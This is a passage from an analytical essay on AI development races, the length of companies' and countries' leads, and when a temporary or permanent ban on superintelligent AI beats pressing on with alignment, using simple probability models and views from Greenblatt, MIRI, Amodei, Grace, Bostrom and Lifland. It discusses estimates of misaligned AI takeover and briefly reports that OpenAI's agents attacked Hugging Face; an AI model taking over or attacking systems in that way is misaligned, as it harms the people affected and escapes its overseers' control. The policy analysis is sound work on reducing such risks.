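Only a bitter rival that is close behind prefers to rush. If it were far behind, it would risk a catastrophe for very little chance of winning. If it had caught up, it would already have a good chance of winning without the extra risk.

A small lead over a bitter rival may therefore be worse than no lead. The leader could try to get much further ahead, but it might do better to make losing less frightening for the rival. In the last row of the table, the rival waits because it would lose 20 instead of 60 if defeated. A promise from the leader to share the benefits might reduce the loss in this way.

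Stafford and colleagues also find that safety improvements can backfire when competitors are holding back from the riskiest technologies. If better methods meant that rushing had only a 15% chance of causing catastrophe, the level rival in the table would lose 27 by rushing and 30 by waiting. It would therefore start to rush, and the risk from its project would rise from zero to 15%. This resembles Guest and colleagues' dangerous valley, except that here competition makes the developer willing to go ahead.

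States often misjudge how far ahead or behind they are. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Trager, 2024) reviews research suggesting that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety. A state that learns it is far behind may give up the race, which lowers the risk. The paper gives the example of the race for the first atomic bomb, in which Manhattan Project scientists feared that Germany would get the bomb first and only later learned how far behind the German programme was.

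In the paper's own model, revealing everyone's capabilities is usually safer than having each state know only its own. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are close drastically reduce safety. The first effect normally outweighs the second, unless a small advantage in performance nearly guarantees victory. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins, so even a tiny advantage is decisive, which may partly explain why openness looks more dangerous there. A race to superintelligent AI might resemble their model if the first system could quickly stop all the others.

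### What more time might be worth

Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 post, *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, compares several levels of effort the world could make to reduce that risk. Plan D is roughly the present situation, with perhaps ten people inside each company trying to put safety measures in place. Plan A is a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown. His tentative estimates of the risk that AI takes over, reported in *The current bottleneck is political will*, are about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A.

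By these estimates, Plan A removes about five-sixths of the risk, but they are one researcher's judgements. Besides providing more time, Plan A has governments enforce safety measures that companies might otherwise skip, so the estimates do not show how much a longer lead would help a company that is still competing.

Plan C in the AI 2040 roadmap comes closer to that case. A responsible company leads by one to 12 months and is willing to sacrifice a lot to reduce the risk. Even so, the roadmap describes a takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the most likely outcome. This is hard to reconcile with a risk of 45% under Plan D, where developers make less effort. Perhaps "most likely" means only that a takeover is more likely than any other single outcome. The roadmap also describes itself as a very rough draft, so its wording may not reflect a careful estimate.

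The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a version of Plan A in detail. In the scenario, superintelligent AI would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. The group calls this a recommendation, not a prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, said in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that the aim was to replace the race with roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development.

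The proposal would also spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In an unrestricted race, this would probably shorten the leader's lead. Under an agreement that holds everybody back, the time for safety work doesn't depend on anyone's lead, so having more developers would do less harm to alignment. (Each of them would still be another actor that could break the agreement.)

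### Leads in 2026

Actual leads are much shorter than a decade. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI reported in July 2026 that the second-longest stay at the top, by OpenAI's o1, was a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top place has changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took it from GPT-4 in February 2024. The median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

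The seven-week figure probably understates how long companies lead, because it measures how long each model stays in first place. A company that replaces its own best model keeps its lead. Companies may also release models more often than they used to, which would shorten each model's stay even if rivals were no closer.

The measurements are too rough to show who leads at a given moment. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. At that rate, a seven-week lead is two points, and Epoch's margin of error for a single model can be that large. GPT-5.1, for example, scored 150.2, with a range from 148.4 to 151.9. Before April 2024 the best score rose by only about eight points a year, so a gap of eight points, which used to be a year's progress, is now little more than six months' progress.

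The gap between countries is longer. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, while Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In data up to December 2025, the best American model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 154.0 points, and the best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, scored 145.3. At 15 points a year, that difference also equals about seven months of progress. The gap may have narrowed since then. Chinese companies make some of the best open-weight models, and those trailed the closed frontier by an average of only four months in early 2026.

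If an American developer paused by itself, another American company might overtake it within weeks. If all the American developers paused together, they might have about seven months before a Chinese company caught up, close to the six months Scher and colleagues estimated for an American pause. In the example at the start of this section, seven weeks is enough for the safety work 10% of the time and seven months is enough 41% of the time. The American companies could therefore gain a lot of time by agreeing among themselves to pause, before any treaty with China. Such an agreement would be a small weakest-link effort, since any company that carried on would leave the others less time.

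### Leads that outsiders cannot see

The index covers only models that outsiders can test, and a company may have a better one it has not released. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's partners used to find and fix software flaws before the public could use it. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was also for OpenAI's internal use only.

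Release dates can therefore mislead about the length of a lead. Epoch's data on the gap between the United States and China list both the publication of OpenAI's o3 on 20 December 2024 and its release on 16 April 2025. An Alibaba model released on 25 July 2025 scored 145.3, slightly less than o3's 146.8. Alibaba had thus almost caught up 100 days after o3's release, or 217 days after its publication. Neither count is exact, because OpenAI may have changed o3 before releasing it and Alibaba may have finished its own model well before July.

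Secrecy can even make a company that is behind appear to lead. Suppose one company reaches a capability in January but releases nothing until June, while a rival reaches it in March and releases its model in April. The rival appears to lead by two months, although it is two months behind.

A leader that wants to spend its lead on safety has to guess how long that lead is. If it believes it is six months ahead but a rival's unreleased system is only two months behind, it may lose first place in the middle of its safety work. If it underestimates its lead, it may rush when it has plenty of time. Companies could reduce this uncertainty by letting a trusted outsider compare their internal systems, but results from race models are mixed on whether the companies should learn the outcome. Discovering that the race is close might lead them to cut back on safety.

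### What automated research does to a lead

AI that can do AI research may widen the gap in capability without giving the leader any more time. Suppose a leader is six months ahead when its system begins to automate research and triples its pace of progress. Its rival continues at the old pace and reaches the same point six months later. By then the leader has made 18 months' worth of ordinary progress, so its lead in capability has tripled. But the rival can now work three times as fast too, and it covers the same ground in six months, so the leader is still only six months ahead.

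A six-month lead may be worth more if AI also speeds up safety research. If AI triples the pace, the leader can do 18 months' worth of safety work before the rival catches up. If AI speeds up work on capabilities but not on safety, the leader has to make a much more powerful system safe with no more time than before.

The lead in time gets longer if the rival cannot make the same progress as quickly as the leader did. With fewer chips, for instance, the rival's automated researchers might only double its pace, so it would take nine months instead of six to make the same 18 months' worth of progress. The leader could also keep its best system for internal use, so that rivals could not train their own models on its output.

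Selling access would have the opposite effect. Suppose the leader starts renting out its automated researchers after two months, and they triple the rival's pace too. The rival then needs 40 days, instead of four months, to reach the point where the leader began to automate research. The lead falls from six months to a little over three. Companies have a strong reason to sell access, since customers will pay a lot for a system that can do expert research.

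There are early signs that AI is speeding up work inside AI companies. Epoch AI found that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, added code representing very high effort on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later. Codex is one software project, and writing code is only part of AI research, so this finding does not show how much faster OpenAI is developing new models.

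Theft could end a lead of any length in a day. If a rival stole the weights of the leader's system six months after the system began to automate research, the rival would gain 18 months' worth of ordinary progress. A company that plans to spend six months on safety therefore has to protect the system throughout that time, when it is more valuable to a thief than anything the company has built before.

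## When a ban beats alignment, when it does not, and how the two combine

Most proposals for a ban would postpone superintelligent AI, and somebody would presumably try to build it once the ban ended. The useful comparison is therefore between building it now and building it later, with the risk that a defector builds it in between. We can put both choices on one scale, the chance of avoiding catastrophe, with four probabilities:

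- A is the chance of success if development goes ahead now.
- s is the chance that a temporary ban holds for its full term.
- a′ is the chance of success when development resumes after the ban.
- a_d is the chance that a defector's system happens to be safe.

Going ahead now succeeds with probability A. A temporary ban succeeds with probability

s × a′ + (1 − s) × a_d

because either the ban holds and developers try again with better methods, or it breaks and everything depends on the defector's system. If a′ is higher than a_d, the ban is the better choice when

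s > (A − a_d)/(a′ − a_d)

Suppose A is 40%, the first mover's odds in the earlier examples, and ten years of safety research would double that to 80%. Suppose also that a defector's system has only a 10% chance of being safe, because the defector works in secret and in a hurry. The threshold is then 30/70, or about 43%. The table applies this threshold to three ten-year bans from the earlier calculations, in which each actor has a 1% chance per year of making an attempt that would succeed unless stopped.

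| Ten-year ban | Chance that it holds (s) | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 5 actors, no enforcement | 61% | 52% |
| 20 actors, no enforcement | 13% | 19% |
| 20 actors, 90% of attempts stopped | 82% | 67% |

Going ahead without a ban gives a 40% chance of a safe outcome, so the first and third bans are worth having. The second is worse than no ban, because it will probably end with a defector building a system that is much less likely to be safe than the one the ban prevented.

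### Which input matters most

The next table shows how the 43% threshold moves when one input changes by ten percentage points and the others stay the same.

| Input | Threshold if it is 10 points lower | Threshold if it is 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| A (40%) | 29% | 57% |
| a′ (80%) | 50% | 38% |
| a_d (10%) | 50% | 33% |

A matters most, and informed people disagree about it more than about any other input. Some put it below 10%, while others think good practice could bring it close to 100%. But none of the changes in the table reverses the conclusion about any of the three bans. The five-actor ban would be a mistake only if A were above 52%, and the unenforced twenty-actor ban would be worthwhile only if A were below 19%.

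Next is s, the chance that the ban holds. Raising s by ten percentage points raises a ban's chance of success by seven. For the five-actor ban, raising a′ by ten points adds six, and raising a_d by ten adds four. Enforcement can raise s by much more than ten points, as the difference between 13% and 82% shows.

The same formula works with Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of an AI takeover, which are 45% with little effort and 7% under a strong international agreement. The first gives an A of 55%, and the second gives an a′ of 93% if it describes an agreement that holds. With a_d still at 10%, the threshold is 54%.

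In two extreme cases, s does not affect whether a ban is worthwhile. If a′ is lower than A, a ban is a mistake even if it is certain to hold. This could happen if chips and algorithms kept improving during the ban and AI then advanced explosively when it ended. If a_d is higher than A, and a′ is higher still, a ban is worthwhile even if it is certain to break. For example, a defector in the ninth year could use nine years of published safety research.

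Enforcement could also cause a catastrophe of its own, such as a nuclear war over a bombed data centre. A 5% chance of this would raise the threshold from 43% to 46% and lower the odds of the well-enforced ban from 67% to 64%. A risk of that size matters, but it would not change the conclusion in this example.

### How long a ban should last

A longer ban gives researchers more time, but it also gives defectors more opportunities to break it. To see how these effects trade off, suppose the risk of failure starts at 60% and safety research cuts it by two-thirds every ten years. The chance of success after a decade is then 80%, as before.

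| Length of ban | 5 actors, no enforcement | 20 actors, no enforcement | 20 actors, 90% of attempts stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 years | 48% | 38% | 50% |
| 5 years | 53% | 30% | 60% |
| 10 years | 52% | 19% | 67% |
| 20 years | 41% | 11% | 66% |
| 40 years | 22% | 10% | 50% |

The best length is about seven years for the five-actor ban and about 13 for the well-enforced one. Better enforcement makes any given ban safer and also makes a longer ban worthwhile. If the number of capable actors grew over time, the best length would be shorter.

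Extending the ban by a year is worthwhile if research that year raises a′ by more than the chance of the ban breaking multiplied by the gap between a′ and a_d. With five actors and no enforcement, the ban has about a 5% chance of breaking in any year. After five years, the gap is 55 points, so the risk of a break in the next year subtracts a little under three points, while research adds more than three and a half. After ten years, the risk subtracts about three and a half points and research adds only two. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, reaches a similar rule for the general case where civilisation faces other dangers while it waits. The best time to build is when the proportional rate at which safety improves has fallen to the rate at which those dangers accumulate.

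A permanent ban never reaches a′, so it must hold forever. It will eventually fail if its yearly risk of failure stays constant at any level above zero. The well-enforced ban on 20 actors has a yearly risk of about 2%, which gives it a 37% chance of lasting 50 years, 14% of lasting a century and 2% of lasting two centuries. Cutting the yearly risk to a tenth would make the ban last about ten times as long on average, but its chance of surviving would still fall towards zero over time.

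A ban has a real chance of lasting indefinitely only if its yearly risk of breaking falls fast enough that the risks for all future years add up to a finite total. If the 2% risk fell by a tenth of its value each year, the ban would have an 82% chance of never breaking. If it fell by a fiftieth each year, the chance would be 37%. If it fell to half its original level in the second year, a third in the third and so on, the decline would be too slow and the ban would eventually break.

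Several things might reduce the risk. Secret projects would have fewer chips to use as unmonitored ones wore out, provided nobody made new ones outside the monitored system. Specialists in the forbidden research would retire without training successors. Inspectors would gain experience, and the norm against building superintelligence might become as strong as the one against using nuclear weapons. People might also lose interest in superintelligence if weaker AI gave them most of what they wanted from it.

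But algorithms might improve faster than all of this could compensate for. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) mentions an extreme case in which a pause holds until people can run superintelligent AI on consumer hardware, and then nobody can govern it. A permanent ban would therefore have to suppress research indefinitely, while a temporary ban needs to do so only until alignment is good enough. This makes progress on alignment the most dependable way for a ban to end well.

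### Yudkowsky and Soares: going ahead is nearly hopeless

Yudkowsky and Soares favour a global ban chiefly because they put A close to zero. In *The Problem*, MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them, so they can neither set a system's goals precisely nor check which goals it has. Training tends to produce a rough substitute for the intended goal. Evolution similarly gave people a taste for sugar and fat, which led them to good food before junk food existed. Many problems in aligning a superintelligent system also do not arise in weaker ones, so developers would have to solve them on the first real attempt.

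To represent this view, suppose A is 5%, a_d is 2% and a′ is 60%. The threshold is then only 5%, and even the unenforced ban on 20 actors meets it. That ban is worth trying even though it will probably fail, because the alternative is nearly hopeless.

This helps explain why Yudkowsky moved so far from his 2008 preference for local strategies over unanimous ones, even if he is no more optimistic about unanimity. His local strategy depended on a careful builder finishing before anyone less careful, and he no longer expects any builder to be careful enough. The treaty MIRI drafted also does not require unanimity, because a coalition led by the United States and China would enforce it against countries that refused to join. In his 2008 terms, it is closer to a majoritarian strategy.

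This argument weakens the case for a short ban. If weaker systems do not show the problems that matter, researchers who can study only those systems will learn slowly, and a′ will take a long time to rise. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to accept this. Bostrom notes that their proposed treaty has no end date, although they appear to favour building superintelligence eventually, perhaps with the help of people genetically engineered for exceptional intelligence. Suppose a′ took 50 years to reach 80%. The well-enforced ban would have a 37% chance of lasting that long, and the overall chance of success would be 31%, which is low but much better than 5%.

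Someone who put A at 90% could accept every other number in this argument and still reject the ban. So evidence about how hard alignment is would be the most useful for settling the dispute.

### Amodei and Grace: can a halt hold?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, is "fundamentally untenable". He thought the recipe for powerful AI was so simple that if one company declined to build it, others would do so almost as quickly. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to enforce an agreement with them to stop. This means a very low s in the formula. He also thought it mattered who defected, because an authoritarian state could use even an aligned system to dominate everyone else.

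That was in January, and by September he was calling for the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for the change: AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He wrote that studying them would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models are far more informative, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

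He still rejects a halt. In November he wrote that pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed AI could be built safely.

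Amodei's estimate of how much a year or two could achieve supports a short ban, if one could hold. Suppose that two years of research would halve the risk. With the original A of 40%, a two-year ban on 20 actors would give a 50% chance of success even without enforcement. If A is already 90%, halving the risk raises a′ only to 95%, and the ban needs a 94% chance of holding. The well-enforced ban has a 96% chance, which is just enough. Amodei's case against even a short halt therefore depends on his doubts about enforcement or on a high estimate of A.

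Amodei does seem to have a high estimate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with fixed odds, since the risk depends on how carefully developers train, examine and hold back their systems. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Amodei asserts more than argues that the right choices can make the risk very small. Mowshowitz grants that careful work handles most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for superintelligence. They again disagree about A, and good behaviour in today's systems cannot settle the disagreement if MIRI is right that the worst problems appear only later.

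Katja Grace of AI Impacts disagrees with Amodei's January essay mainly about s. In her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, she complained that people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down without examining the idea carefully. She pointed out that societies have often held back technologies with large benefits, including nuclear power, human cloning, genetically modified crops and many kinds of medical research. Early researchers in genetic engineering paused some of their own experiments. She also rejected the assumption that countries must race, since persuading people that the winner would probably die too may be enough to change their behavior.

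Her examples show that commercial value alone does not make a technology unstoppable. They are weaker evidence that a strict ban would work, because no government thought that forgoing human cloning would make it lose a war, and most of these restraints could be useful without being universal. Germany, for example, could close its nuclear power stations while France kept its own running. But much of her case is for slowing down, which is less demanding than a ban. A measure that delays all the main developers by a year succeeds even if none of them ever stops.

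More recent work on verification is also relevant to s. In the plan that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, each country would regulate its own companies while other countries checked on them. About 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare, and the initial equipment for checking them would cost less than ten billion dollars. This answers part of Amodei's objection that no enforcement mechanism exists. The remaining 1% is still a problem, since it amounts to about 171,000 H100s.

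### Bostrom: the cost of delay

Bostrom accepts that the risks may be high, but he measures success differently. About 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year, and an aligned superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. Suppose people alive now have 40 years left on average, and success would extend that to 1,400 by keeping everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If the only options are to build immediately or never, and x is the chance that everyone dies, building increases life expectancy when

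(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. MIRI's estimate of "upward of 90%" could fall below that limit, so Bostrom could accept a figure as pessimistic as MIRI's and still prefer building now to never building. He differs from a ban's supporters here because he counts years of life for people who already exist, while they mostly count the chance that humanity survives.

He does not recommend building immediately in every case. When people can wait for safety to improve, his basic model has them launch once the risk falls to

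p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the present yearly risk of death (1/40), m₁ is the risk after success (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the danger. If the danger falls to a third of its level every ten years, as in the table of ban lengths, r is about 0.11 and p is 18%. People should then wait 11 years if the risk starts at 60%, and 15 years if it starts at 95%. Bostrom finds that most cases call for shorter delays, but on these assumptions even someone who cares only about the life expectancy of people alive today has reason to want a ban of about a decade.

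Like the AI 2040 roadmap, Bostrom favours a late pause, once developers have a system that could become superintelligent but before they deploy it widely. Researchers could then test the actual system, and he expects the first months of the pause to be the most productive. He advises moving quickly towards that point and slowly after it. But with a late pause, rivals would be closer to success, the prize would be more obvious, and any rival could break the agreement within weeks. An early ban may produce less research per year but be much easier to keep.

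The 97% figure depends heavily on the assumed benefits. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. The model also treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to certain death for 97% of people while the rest gain 1,400 years each. Few people would accept the second outcome, which suggests that life expectancy leaves out something they care about. The model also gives no weight to people born later. Bostrom acknowledges this and notes that if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström classes both Bostrom's paper and an essay by Amodei as arguments for acceleration, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

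Even those who reject Bostrom's way of measuring success need to take it into account, because some of the people who decide whether to defect may share it. He points out that old and sick people have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. Unlike a younger successor, an elderly head of state who hoped to live for centuries would have a personal reason to break a ban. Binder finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept greater risks than humanity as a whole should, and concludes that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger.

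### How the routes help each other

A ban gives alignment researchers more time, which is why a′ can be higher than A. Alignment research also makes a failed ban less dangerous. Suppose researchers publish methods during the ban that raise a defector's chance of building a safe system from 10% to 30%. The odds of success under the five-actor ban then rise from 52% to 60%. Under the unenforced ban on 20 actors, they rise from 19% to 37%, nearly as good as going ahead. Governments that doubt a ban will hold therefore have a strong reason to pay for safety research while it lasts, though they would have to withhold any results that also made AI more capable.

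Evidence about alignment can also change minds about restraint. For example, the attack on Hugging Face helped persuade Amodei, the head of a leading developer, to support a slowdown he had recently considered impossible. His rivals responded well, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

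Neither of the two governments that matter most welcomed the slowdown. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026) reports that Trump rejected it and that China's Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Evidence that persuades engineers may not persuade a government that sees AI as a contest between states.

An agreement among the leading developers could protect the time they need for safety. Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators who would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. They would check how the company trains and tests its systems, and they could also confirm that it had stopped training, so they would be useful for a ban as well as for alignment. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* explains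 that they may need an exemption from antitrust law to do this.

He also suggests checkpoints, where a developer could not take a system past a certain level of capability until it showed evidence of specific safety properties. This amounts to a ban that ends when alignment succeeds instead of on a fixed date. It avoids having to guess how long the research will take, but it depends on tests that a misaligned system cannot pass.

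### How they get in each other's way

A ban that only cautious developers obey can be worse than no ban. In the earlier example of a race, three cautious developers each had a 60% chance of building a safe system, and two hasty ones each had a 10% chance. If all five are equally likely to finish first, the chance of a safe outcome is 40%. If only the three cautious developers obey a ban, that chance falls to 10%.

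Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently in the United States, Common Dreams reports. Such a law alone would leave Chinese developers free to continue. It could still help if it convinced China that an American promise to stop would survive the next election. Bostrom warns that a ban could exempt national security and so move the work from companies to military projects with less oversight.

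Hope that alignment will succeed can also weaken support for a ban. A government that expects its own developers to align superintelligence has less reason to accept inspections or give up building it. The companies that know most about alignment have a financial interest in believing they will succeed. Bostrom observes that if governments ignore a call to stop and no catastrophe follows, people may take the next call less seriously, even if the danger has grown.

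The hardest conflict between the two approaches concerns China. Amodei wants to deny chips and chipmaking equipment to autocracies for a few years, which would give democratic countries a longer lead to spend on safety. That raises A if developers use the time well. But the export controls may also convince the Chinese government that talk of safety is a way to keep China behind, as the Global Times already claims, and make it less willing to join a ban.

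Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that lengthening the lead will not be enough, because making the risk very small would take many years, far more than the American lead over China. Amodei has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers use a new model to build its successors. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. It also estimates that Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next model by at least six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days. These estimates come from an uncertain model, but even a large error would not turn months into many years. Lifland and Amodei differ mainly on how quickly a′ rises with time.

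Lifland instead proposes trying the routes in order. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then work hard for an international slowdown. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume, as slowly as they could without losing.

This plan treats a ban that nobody agrees to differently from one that somebody secretly breaks. A failed negotiation is visible, so the careful developers can go back to work, while a secret defector may finish before they know they need to resume. Suppose a successful agreement would give a 67% chance of avoiding catastrophe, like the well-enforced ban, and a failed attempt would shrink the leaders' lead and reduce their odds from 40% to 35%. Trying is worthwhile if the negotiations have more than a 16% chance of success. If China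 used the talks to catch up and the leaders' odds fell to 20%, the negotiations would need about a 43% chance of success to be worthwhile. The United States could limit that loss by setting a deadline for the talks and asking early for proof that Chinese developers had paused too.
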